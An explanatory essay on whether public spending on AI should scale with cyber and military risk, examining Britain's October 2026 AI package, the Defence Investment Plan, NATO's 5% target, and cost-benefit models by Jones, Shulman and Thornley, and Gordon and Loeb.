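# Should public investment in AI match the cyber and military risk from AI?

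## What governments spend and what the question means

Public investment in AI is government money for AI used in defence or security, for testing AI models, or for building a national AI industry. In October 2026 the British government added more than £600 million to such investment. In December an official of NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European countries, reported a tenfold rise in the alliance's spending on cyber defence. Governments justify much of this spending by the danger from AI. Attackers can use AI to find flaws in software, armed forces can use it to find and strike targets faster, and ministers also warn of new biological threats. Whether spending should therefore grow with the danger depends on what "grow with the danger" means and on what the announced sums include.

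Public investment in AI pays for four kinds of work. Cyber defence means finding weaknesses in computer systems, detecting intruders and recovering from attacks. Military capability means using AI in weapons, targeting, intelligence and planning. Testing and safety research studies what AI models can do, how they fail and how to control them. Spending on national industry supports a country's own AI companies, chip designers and researchers, usually to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. One grant can fall into more than one category. For example, a ministry that pays a domestic start-up to build an intrusion detector is funding both cyber defence and national industry, and it can report the spending under either heading.

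### Three meanings of "scaled to risk"

Suppose a water company supplies a million people through a legacy system, an old computer system that is hard to update or secure. The company's exposure is what it stands to lose to an attack, given its systems, their weaknesses and who depends on them. A successful attack would stop the supply for days and cost the company, households and businesses a total of £200 million. If the probability of such an attack is 2% a year, the expected loss (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size) is £4 million a year. If attackers then get AI tools and the probability rises to 3%, the expected loss rises to £6 million a year. The extra £2 million is the AI-added risk, the part of the expected loss that would not exist if attackers had no AI.

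A measure is proportionate when it fits the danger it addresses. People judge that fit by the measure's size, by its effect or by comparison with other uses of the money, so "scaled to risk" can mean quite different rules.

If spending should rise in proportion to the risk, a 50% increase in expected loss raises the budget from £1 million to £1.5 million. This rule preserves any error in the starting figure. A government that had spent only £200,000 would also satisfy it by moving to £300,000.

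A rule that sets spending at a fixed share of the risk takes no account of current spending. At a share of 10%, the budget would be £600,000, which is less than the government already spends, even though the danger has grown. The budget also depends on the share chosen, and the size of the risk is no reason to choose 10% over 5% or 40%.

The remaining rule sets spending by what the money achieves. Suppose another £1 million a year would replace the legacy system and cut the probability of a successful attack from 3% to 1%. The expected loss would fall by £4 million, which is more than the replacement costs. A further £1 million for round-the-clock monitoring would cut the probability only from 1% to 0.9%, and the expected loss by £200,000. A government that follows this rule buys the replacement but not the monitoring, and spends £2 million in all. It bases the decision on the marginal risk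 reduction, which is the fall in expected loss from the next unit of spending.

The replacement in this example removes twice as much risk as AI added, because a sound system also stops attackers without AI. If it would have cut the pre-AI probability from 2% to 1%, it was worth its price even before AI. A government can therefore cite AI as the reason for a purchase that was already overdue, and the purchase can still be a good one.

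### The British package of October 2026

Governments tend to announce a sum alongside a danger without explaining how the danger determines the sum. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) is typical. On 24 October, four days before the annual Budget, the ministry announced £120 million more for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. It gave £60 million to a National Cyber Shield, which is to use agentic AI (AI that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) in the country's cyber defences. Another £70 million will set up a centre that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. A biosecurity initiative received £165 million, and the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, £60 million more.

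These five sums come to £475 million. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) lists four more items, which bring the total to £606 million: £60 million for buying research and development from AI companies, £18 million for a chip design academy, £30 million for local partnerships and £23 million over three years for an institute on the economics of AI. About two thirds of the total goes to security in a broad sense and the rest to industry, regions and economic research. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the total was more than £700 million by Budget day.

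Even the security funding is only partly for AI. Of the £165 million for biosecurity, £100 million pays for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The other £65 million goes to biological surveillance and medical countermeasures for priority pathogens, both of which would also be useful in a natural epidemic. The laboratory will also get up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those credits come from companies, so they are not public investment, and including them makes the project look up to three times as large.

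The words "additional" and "more" refer to earlier commitments. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* recorded £240 million for the AI Security Institute in the spending plans of June 2025, so the October money increases that by half. The same plans included up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit. *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute* (Learmouth, 2026) reported that Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced £500 million in March 2026 for starting and scaling AI companies. This was probably the same £500 million under a new description, in which case adding the two announcements to get £1 billion would count the same money twice.

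### Military money, announced twice and moved around

Britain's military budget is much larger, and the AI spending in it is harder to isolate. *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), from the UK government, sets out £298 billion of defence spending over four years. The items whose stated purpose is AI total £300 million, or 0.1 per cent of that. They are £100 million for a taskforce that gets AI tools to the forces quickly, £100 million for a programme of decision support and preparation for more powerful AI, £80 million for software that helps army commanders make decisions, and £20 million for sorting data from underwater surveillance.

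AI is also part of bigger projects. The same plan includes £1.8 billion for a "digital targeting web" that connects sensors to weapons, £370 million for an army system that speeds up finding and striking targets, and over £5 billion for uncrewed systems. Ministers expect defence investment in AI to be "much larger than specific AI programmes" because so many other programmes contain it. Britain's military AI budget for the four years is therefore between £300 million and several billion pounds, depending on whether these wider projects are counted, and no published budget line separates spending on the software from spending on the drones that carry it.

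The plan also commits £2.5 billion over four years to the cyber and electromagnetic domain, with £1.4 billion for cyber and £1.1 billion for electromagnetic work, which involves using and jamming radio signals. One £130 million project in that chapter protects troops from radio-controlled bombs and small drones. The £2.5 billion is meant to "sustain and develop" the force, so part of it funds existing work.

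The government published the plan on 30 June 2026, the same day as the Prime Minister's Office's *£15 billion new funding boost to transform Armed Forces* (2026). The £2.5 billion appeared again on 9 December in the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026), which introduced a National Cyber Action Plan with new duties for organisations and presented the money as backing for a stronger offensive cyber posture. In June the government had emphasised the forces' freedom of action and the country's defence against daily attacks. The News International's *UK bets £2.5 billion on a major offensive cyber warfare push* (2026) reported the money as a new pledge and left out the electromagnetic share. The Cabinet Office also cited £194 million for cyber security from the Budget, which includes the £60 million for the Cyber Shield that the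 Treasury had announced in October. The £2.5 billion is easily confused with a separate package of the same size for AI and quantum technology, covered in Public Sector Executive's *Chancellor unveils record investment to secure UK’s position as AI world leader*, which is industrial funding and not part of the armed forces' cyber budget.

An increase in one ministry's budget can also come from cuts to others. The June plan gave defence £15 billion more than ministers had agreed a year earlier. Civil Service World's *Defence Investment Plan largely funded by reallocating departments’ capital budgets* (2026) traced most of the funding to other departments. Each gives up at least 1% of its capital budget, and the transport and energy departments give up more. Those budgets pay for things like rail and power infrastructure, so an estimate of the plan's full effect on national safety would have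 to subtract any safety benefits the lost projects would have brought.

A change in definition can also change a total. The UK government's *Spring Statement 2025* (2025) committed to spending 2.5% of GDP on defence by 2027. By June 2025 the government was giving the figure as 2.6%, and Robinson, in *UK Spending Plans Set Out, Defence Sees Boost*, noted that this included the intelligence agencies. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) in London estimated that going from 2.3% of GDP, Britain's level in 2024, to 3.5% would cost £36 billion a year in current terms. That implies a GDP of about £3,000 billion, so a tenth of a percentage point is £3 billion a year, nearly five times the yearly average of the £2.5 billion for cyber and electromagnetic forces. The agencies also got a real increase of £600 million over the review period, but much of the apparent rise in the defence target probably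 came from the wider definition.

### NATO's 5% target

The same problem exists on a larger scale in NATO. At their 2025 summit in The Hague, members committed to spending 5% of GDP a year on defence by 2035, though Spain got an exemption. Reuters' *NATO defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026) put this at just over double the 2025 level of the European members and Canada. NATO words the target's two parts differently. Members are to spend at least 3.5% on core defence, under a shared definition, and will account for up to 1.5% in broader investments related to defence and security, including civil preparedness, innovation, the defence industry and the protection of critical infrastructure. *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the long-term threat from Russia and the persistent threat of terrorism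 as the declared reasons for the target, which was not set in response to AI.

Cyber spending counts toward both parts of NATO's spending target. The Record, a cyber security news site, expected the core 3.5% to cover military cyber commands and the protection of operational military networks. Civilian cyber security goes into the 1.5%, for which members have no standard definition. NATO wrote a four-page paper on what counts, but Table.Briefings' *Security-related expenditure* (2025) found that it left the definition vague. A government can therefore move an existing programme for hospital networks or port security into the 1.5% and come closer to the target without spending more.

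The early results fit that worry. According to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026), five members should reach 3.5% in 2026, while 17 should reach 1.5%, nine years ahead of the deadline. The gap alone proves little, because the smaller target is easier to reach. But outsiders can hardly check the count of 17, because NATO's official spending figures leave out progress on the 1.5%, as ICDS (2026), an Estonian research centre, pointed out. For combined totals, they have to rely on governments' own claims, such as the Estonian prime minister's figure of almost 7%.

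The tenfold rise in NATO's cyber defence spending is smaller than it sounds, because it almost certainly covers only what NATO spends as an organisation. DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026) reported the rise on 2 December in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says*. According to InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026), yearly spending went from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. That is too little to cover the national budgets of 32 countries, since Britain's military cyber line alone averages £350 million a year. The official, Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, also gave hostile activity by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as one reason for the rise, so only some of it is a response to AI.

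### The sums as shares of GDP

The British shares below use the GDP of £3,000 billion implied by the IFS estimate. NATO estimated its members' core defence spending in 2025 at more than $1.4 trillion in 2021 prices. Defence Matters gave the total as 2.77% of GDP, which implies a combined GDP of about $50 trillion. The EU figure comes from The Brussels Times' *Belgium reaches NATO target for defence spending* (2026).

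| Who spends | What the figure counts | Sum | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | All Ministry of Defence spending, 2026/27 | £68.3 billion | 2.3% |
| UK | Military cyber and electromagnetic forces, yearly average over four years | £625 million | 0.02% |
| UK | Military programmes that name AI as their purpose, yearly average over four years | £75 million | 0.003% |
| UK | Cyber Shield and vulnerability centre, whole sum | £130 million | 0.004% |
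| UK | Addition for the AI Security Institute, whole sum | £120 million | 0.004% |
| UK | AI and biosecurity, whole sum | £165 million | 0.006% |
| UK | Addition for the Sovereign AI Fund, whole sum | £60 million | 0.002% |
| NATO as an organisation | Its own cyber defence, per year | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Under 0.002% of members' GDP |
| NATO members | All core defence, 2025 | Over $1.4 trillion (2021 prices) | 2.77% |
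| EU countries in NATO | All defence, 2025 | – | 2.5% |

The table divides the full amount of each of the four British sums from October by a single year's GDP, so it overstates the yearly share of any sum spread over several years. The rows for all defence include soldiers' pay, ships and ammunition, so setting the EU's 2.5% against the 0.004% for Britain's AI cyber defence would compare an entire military budget with one part of a civilian one.

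The EU row also leaves out some of the commitments European governments have taken on. Janes (2026), a defence intelligence company, counts the EU's €150 billion SAFE fund among a growing set of security-related debts that will probably limit further defence spending, and it notes that security-related support to Ukraine counts towards the NATO target. The NATO average mostly reflects the United States, which accounts for around 60% of the alliance's defence spending, or some $840 billion of the $1.4 trillion.

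## The case for spending in proportion to the danger

The simplest argument for raising spending with the danger comes from insurance. A fair premium equals the expected loss, so if the chance of a fire doubles, the premium doubles too. For the water company in the earlier example, full cover would have cost at least £4 million a year before attackers had AI and at least £6 million afterwards. Most people accept a premium somewhat above the expected loss, because one ruinous loss hurts them more than many small payments. Supporters of higher public spending apply the same reasoning to a country, arguing that when AI makes a disaster more likely, it is worth paying more to remove the risk.

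But insurance compensates for a loss, whereas public spending on AI security is meant to prevent one. A premium of £6 million buys a definite payout, while £6 million of prevention may remove most of the risk or hardly any of it. And no one could pay compensation after a catastrophe that killed everybody. The argument therefore needs a price for lives and an estimate of how much risk the money removes.

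### The value of a statistical life

Governments put a price on small changes in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers estimate this value by asking people what they would pay, or by observing what they spend on safety products and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

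The figure is reliable only for small risks. Martin and Pindyck (2020) note in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that it does not measure what people would pay to avoid certain death or a substantial chance of it, which might be much more. A 1% chance of extinction is a hundred times the risk in the example above, so applying the same price to it is already questionable.

### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this reasoning to the risk that AI kills everyone, either because someone uses it to make a weapon such as an engineered virus or because people lose control of it. Jones, a Stanford economist, starts with Covid-19, a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to it, and many AI researchers put the existential risk from AI above 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million,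 avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than America's yearly GDP per head of about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 5–10% of income a year, before accounting for how well the spending works.

The model adds that allowance. Each person has an income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and mitigation *x*, which is spending that lowers the risk. At the end of a first period of about ten years, humanity dies out with probability δ(*x*), and this probability falls as *x* rises. If humanity survives, people enjoy a future worth *V*. They choose *x* to maximise

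*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*

where *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction they get from consumption now and β is a discount on the future. More mitigation means less consumption today and a better chance of having a future at all. People should keep adding to it until the last dollar costs as much in lost satisfaction as it gains in survival, which gives the condition *u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) β*V*. Multiplying both sides by *x*, dividing by *u*′(*c*)*c* and writing *s* for the share of income that goes to mitigation turns this into

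*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The left side is mitigation spending divided by consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the discounted value of a person's remaining years, measured in years of current consumption. Average American consumption was $56,000 in 2023, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth.

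For a first estimate, Jones sets effectiveness at 0.01, which is so low that 1% more spending would cut a 1% risk only to 0.9999%. Even this weak effect would justify spending about 1.8% of GDP (0.01 × 1% × 180).

Risk multiplied by value of life is an expected loss. For small budgets, then, the formula amounts to spending a share of the expected loss, and the share is the effectiveness. This gives the fixed-share rule the justification it lacked. As long as effectiveness stays the same, a 50% rise in the danger calls for a 50% rise in spending. (For information security the share has a ceiling of about 37% under Gordon and Loeb's limit, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI agents.)

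### Jones's results

In practice, spending becomes less effective as it grows, because the cheapest and best measures come first. In the full model, Jones assumes a 1% extinction risk, half of which no amount of money can remove. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest, and he gives no weight to future generations. The best budget in this baseline case is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how the results change when he varies one assumption at a time.

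| Assumption changed | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
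| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best budget rises with the danger, but not always in proportion. It almost doubles when the initial risk goes from 0.5% to 1%, but grows by less than half when the risk goes from 1% to 2%, because the cheaper reductions are already in place and each further cut in consumption hurts more. Better technology can lower the budget. If spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, people end up safer while spending less.

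Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including an initial risk from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he put the best budget at no less than 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

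The best budget is zero when even the first dollar of mitigation buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. To test for this, Jones multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years of spending, and the value of removing that risk in years of GDP. Spending is worthwhile if the product is above 1, and at baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, or if it worked a fifth as well, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1%. A government can therefore face a serious danger and still be right to spend nothing on it if nobody knows how to reduce it.

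The baseline figure is hard to reconcile with the value of life it rests on. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch arises because the model uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk but values life in single years of consumption, and so counts only one year of the cost. If all ten years count, the product in the test above falls from 3 to 0.3. The best budget at baseline is then zero, as it would be in many more of the simulations. The simple example falls from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18% a year over a decade. In Britain that would still be £5.4 billion a year, far more than the £120 million that the Treasury added for the AI Security Institute. But that figure depends entirely on the guess of 0.01 for effectiveness.

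### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

A case for large budgets therefore needs measures that work much better than those in Jones's baseline. Shulman and Thornley believe such measures exist. From published estimates, they derive a combined risk of about 1.85% that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster will kill at least 5 billion people in the next decade. They propose measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and, in their judgement, lower that risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

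Their calculation uses the standard methods of American agencies. If a catastrophe kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, each American has a 5-in-9 chance of dying in it. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting for ten years at 7% a year, the highest official rate, leaves $646 billion, which is well above the cost. If the risk falls by 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, and the other inputs are less cautious, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

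About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the case does not depend on concern for distant generations. Shulman and Thornley see this as a political advantage over longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. A government that followed the strongest form of longtermism would have to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would not accept that.

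The 0.1-point figure is the weak part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by claiming that, across a large number of worlds like ours, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That is plausible, but it is not based on measurement. The figure also implies that spending is much more effective than Jones assumes. In his baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 points, so the two analyses differ by a factor of about 20. Part of this gap may reflect a real difference in effectiveness, since biological defences are better understood than ways of controlling advanced AI.

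Biological defences also account for about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise. These include vaccines, protective equipment and monitoring of waste water for new pathogens. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion over the decade. That is about 0.003% of American GDP a year, close to the share of British GDP that the AI Security Institute's £120 million would be if the government spent it in a single year. The analysis therefore supports very high spending on catastrophes in general but only a modest sum for AI research.

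It is also unclear what a much larger sum would buy. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a response to the Stanford model, Lashkari observed that the costs of fighting Covid-19 were well defined, while the nature of an investment against existential AI risk is less clear. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how companies develop AI, so their cost may be slower progress rather than budgeted spending. Lashkari also questioned the surveys behind the risk estimates, because answers change with the wording of the question and people handle small probabilities badly.

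### What people would pay and what governments do pay

Growiec and Prettner (2026) give the highest figures, in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They calculate how much consumption people would give up each year, for ever, to have AI that is certain to be safe instead of AI that might kill everyone. Their low estimate of the danger is a 1% chance of extinction as soon as AI takes over decision-making and a further 1% chance fifty years later. At that level of risk, people would still give up at least 10% of their consumption. The figure is about 25% if the economy grows by 30% a year under safe AI and the discount rate is 3%.

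This is the most people would pay to remove the risk completely, which is different from the best budget. A homeowner might pay £20,000 to stop a house from subsiding, but that is no reason to spend it on repairs that do not work. The amount people would pay also depends on how rich the safe future would be. It falls from about 25% to 15% if growth is 5% a year instead of 30%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. Their estimates imply that successful research would be extremely valuable, but do not measure how much success another billion pounds would bring.

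Governments have not spent on other extinction risks as these models recommend. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly more against AI risk, but compares the value placed on a life with American spending on asteroid defence. By a generous estimate, the United States paid $3 billion to lower the ten-year risk of a devastating strike by 0.0012 percentage points, or about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the value that Jones uses. Voters may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may find such small probabilities hard to judge. Countries also have a reason to let others pay, because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone, as does research that makes AI safer.

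A greater danger can weaken the motive to act. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find that people become more impatient as the risk of extinction rises, because they are less likely to live to see the benefits of what they pay for now. This is a theory of how people behave, not advice to governments, but it suggests that public support for spending may not rise as fast as the danger.

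### Losses of money instead of lives

All of these models put a value on deaths, and most put a value on the end of humanity. A typical cyber attack costs money, and the victim usually recovers. Martin and Pindyck explain that the difference is so large because people give up the things they value least when a disaster takes 5% of everyone's consumption, whereas the victims lose everything when it kills 5% of the population.

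The formula gives a much smaller budget when the harm is economic loss rather than death. Suppose a country faces a 1% chance each year of a cyber attack that would cost 3% of a year's GDP. A loss of 0.03 years then replaces the value of life, which was 180 years of consumption. With effectiveness still at 0.01, the formula gives 0.01 × 1% × 0.03 = 0.0003% of GDP, or about £9 million a year in Britain. That is one 6,000th of the 1.8% in the original example. If the attack were ten times as likely and the spending ten times as effective, the budget would rise to £900 million. The formula can therefore still justify substantial spending on cyber defence, but only if that spending is much more likely to work.

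A loss of 3% is at the severe end. The insurance market Lloyd's modelled an attack on a major financial payments system and estimated an average loss of $3.5 trillion over five years, roughly 3% of one year's world output. Allowing for the probability of such an attack, the expected loss is $140 billion. At an effectiveness of 0.01, that expected loss would justify spending $1.4 billion worldwide over five years.

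Actual attacks have been much smaller. According to HM Treasury's *Cybercrime* (2026), the fall in car production after the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, lowered GDP in September 2025 by 0.17%. That is about 0.014% of a year's GDP, and some of the lost production may have been made up in later months. The Treasury also cited an estimate that an attack on critical infrastructure could temporarily add £30 billion, or 1.1% of GDP, to government borrowing.

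Smaller attacks, however, are frequent enough for their costs to add up. The British government's *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* estimates that significant attacks cost businesses £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5% of GDP. At an effectiveness of 0.01, this would justify spending £147 million a year, and at 0.1, about £1.5 billion. The loss includes attacks that would have happened without AI, and a national budget would need the measured effects of particular programmes instead of these round numbers. Still, the case for spending on ordinary cyber defence has to rest on sums of this size, not on the percentages of GDP calculated by putting a monetary value on extinction.

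### Scenarios that could kill many people

Supporters of proportionate spending reply that the average attack is the wrong basis for setting budgets, because cyber and military dangers carry tail risk, the risk of rare events so large that they account for most of the average harm. The deaths in those events may outweigh all the losses from stolen money and idle factories.

Nuclear war is the clearest example. An intruder in a nuclear command system, or an AI system that misreads a radar signal, could contribute to a launch that no government intended. Shulman and Thornley put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5% over a century and expect such a war to kill billions, mainly through famine. A 0.05% yearly risk of a war that kills 5 billion people averages 2.5 million deaths a year. If AI and cyber operations accounted for only one hundredth of that, they would cause 25,000 expected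 deaths a year. Even at $1 million a life, a tenth of the usual American value, the loss would be $25 billion a year, close to the $28 billion a year in the Lloyd's scenario. The supporters' reply is therefore serious, but the one hundredth is only an illustration, and the estimated loss changes in direct proportion to it.

AI could also help someone start an epidemic. Britain's October package included money to guard against this, though it is neither a cyber attack nor necessarily a military one. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity on how likely people were to cause an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median answer was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The difference of 1.2 points amounts to 1,200 expected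 deaths a year, or $12 billion at $10 million a life. Including epidemics that kill millions would raise these figures.

Attacks on power, water or hospitals could also kill people, though probably far fewer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a major disaster by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyber attacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. However, $100 billion of damage was enough for an event to count, so the 62% includes disasters that kill few people. In a survey reported by the University of Queensland (2026), experts judged 5 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes even with practical countermeasures, but their definition of harm also included financial and societal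 damage.

Some of the deadliest risks can also be reduced with relatively little money. To lower the risk of nuclear war, Shulman and Thornley recommend that governments keep AI out of nuclear command systems and agree not to mount cyber operations against them. Both measures are mainly commitments, and Shulman and Thornley expect their whole nuclear programme, including arms control and inspections, to cost no more than $10 billion over ten years. Biological defence, by contrast, requires laboratories, vaccines and monitoring networks that are expensive to build and run. A budget based on expected deaths would therefore put much of its money into biosecurity and relatively little into the AI weapons and targeting systems that military AI budgets pay for.

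## The case for spending only where money reduces the danger

Critics of proportional spending want governments to set budgets only by how much each extra pound reduces risk, as the water company did when it replaced its legacy system but skipped the round-the-clock monitoring. They can accept that AI makes attacks more likely and more damaging, but they argue that you can't tell from the size of a danger how much the next pound will reduce it. Jones's model allows for this, since its best budget falls to zero when mitigation works badly enough, but it deals with human extinction. For ordinary cyber security, economists usually start from a model that two professors at the University of Maryland published in 2002.

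### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer database. The potential loss *L* is the damage from a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one. The vulnerability *v* is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. If the firm spends *z* more, that probability falls to *S*(*z*, *v*).

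The expected loss is *vL* before the spending and *S*(*z*, *v*)*L* after it, so the firm's net benefit is

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra pound spent on security reduces the chance of a breach, but by less than the pound before it. A firm should then keep spending until the last pound reduces its expected loss by exactly one pound. If even the first pound reduces it by less than that, the firm should spend nothing.

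To get an actual sum, one needs a formula for *S*. The simplest one in the model is *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1), where α measures how well the spending works. The first pound then removes α*vL* pounds of expected loss, and the last worthwhile pound satisfies α*vL*/(α*z* + 1)² = 1. Solving for *z* gives the best budget:

*z* = (√(α*vL*) − 1)/α

A hypothetical payments company would lose £1 billion in a breach. The chance of an attempt this year is 40%, so *L* is £400 million. Half of all attempts succeed, so *v* is 0.5 and the expected loss is £200 million. With α at 0.05 per £1 million, the first £1 million of spending lowers the success rate from 50% to 47.6%. Since α*vL* is 10, the best budget is (√10 − 1)/0.05, or about £43 million. That lowers the success rate to 16% and the expected loss to £63 million. More spending would lower the danger further, but each extra pound would prevent less than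 a pound of expected loss.

If attackers get AI tools and the probability of an attempt doubles to 80%, the expected loss doubles too, but the best budget rises only 61%, to £69 million. The table shows this case and several others, in which the company's security measures work better or worse.

| Case | Expected loss before spending | α per £1 million | Loss removed by the first pound | Best budget | Share of expected loss | Expected loss that remains |
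|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | £200m | 0.05 | £10 | £43m | 22% | £63m |
| Attempts double | £400m | 0.05 | £20 | £69m | 17% | £89m |
| Measures work twice as well | £200m | 0.1 | £20 | £35m | 17% | £45m |
| Measures work less well | £200m | 0.02 | £4 | £50m | 25% | £100m |
| Measures hardly work | £200m | 0.005 | £1 | £0 | 0% | £200m |
| Measures hardly work and attempts double | £400m | 0.005 | £2 | £83m | 21% | £283m |

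The expected loss is £200 million in four of these cases, but the best budget ranges from nothing to £50 million. The company should spend most when its measures work moderately well, because very good measures require little spending and very poor ones are not worth buying.

The last two rows show a limit to the critics' argument. When measures hardly work, the company should spend nothing against an expected loss of £200 million, but £83 million against one of £400 million. Under this formula the best budget is zero only while *L* is no more than 1/(α*v*), so any measure that works at all becomes worth buying if the potential loss is large enough. The size of the danger therefore still matters, but it has no fixed relation to the budget. At the original α, doubling the expected loss from £40 million to £80 million more than doubles the best budget, from £8 million to £20 million.

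### When the larger expected loss deserves less money

Gordon and Loeb also tried a formula in which very vulnerable systems are expensive to protect. Here *S* equals *v* raised to the power α*z* + 1. For a potential loss of $400,000 and an α of 0.00001 per dollar, they found that spending pays only when vulnerability (*v*) is between about 0.1 and 0.7.

For example, two databases might each have a potential loss of $400,000. If the first has a vulnerability of 0.4, its expected loss is $160,000 and its best budget is about $42,000. If the second has a vulnerability of 0.8, its expected loss is $320,000, but its best budget is zero because the first dollar would remove only 71 cents of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to sell a business unit. So many employees and outside contacts may know about the sale that even mild protection of the secret would cost too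 much.

A larger risk can also warrant less spending when the vulnerable systems are cheap to improve. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) gives the example of a hypothetical household appliance manufacturer that buys protection for its databases in steps of $1 million. A breach of either of two of its databases would cost $100 million. The first has an 80% chance of a breach and the second a 20% chance, so their expected losses are $80 million and $20 million. The first gets $3 million and the second $4 million, because $3 million is enough to cut the first database's expected loss to $1.25 million, and a fourth million could not pay for itself.

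If AI raised the vulnerability of a government's old systems from 0.4 to 0.8, the best amount to spend on gradual improvements to them would fall to zero under the formula with expensive protection. Replacing the systems could still be worthwhile, because replacement is a single large purchase and both formulas describe spending that a firm can increase pound by pound.

### The 37% limit

The best-known result of the model is an upper limit on spending. Under the second formula, each extra pound removes the same fraction of whatever breach probability is left. If *r* is the expected loss that the first pound removes, the best budget as a share of the whole expected loss is

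ln(*r*)/*r*

This share is zero when *r* is 1, peaks at 1/*e* (about 37%) when *r* is *e* (about 2.72), and then falls. Under the formula in the payments example, the share is (√*r* − 1)/*r*, which never exceeds 25%. Gordon and Loeb also allow the denominator of the payments formula to be raised to a power above 1. As that power grows, the ceiling rises towards 37% but never reaches it.

ActiveCyber (2026), a cyber security site, describes the model as a widely applied benchmark for planning security budgets. But 37% is a maximum, and treating it as a target can waste money. With that target, the payments company would spend £74 million, which is £31 million more than its best budget, and the extra money would reduce its expected loss by only £21 million.

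The limit also depends on the shape of *S*. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) reviews several attempts to test whether the limit holds. Hausken (2006) tried other shapes, including one in which early spending achieves little, later spending achieves a lot and returns then fade. With shapes like this, the best budget can exceed 37% of the expected loss and can jump from zero to a large sum when vulnerability rises slightly. A government that judged such a programme by its first million pounds would wrongly reject it.

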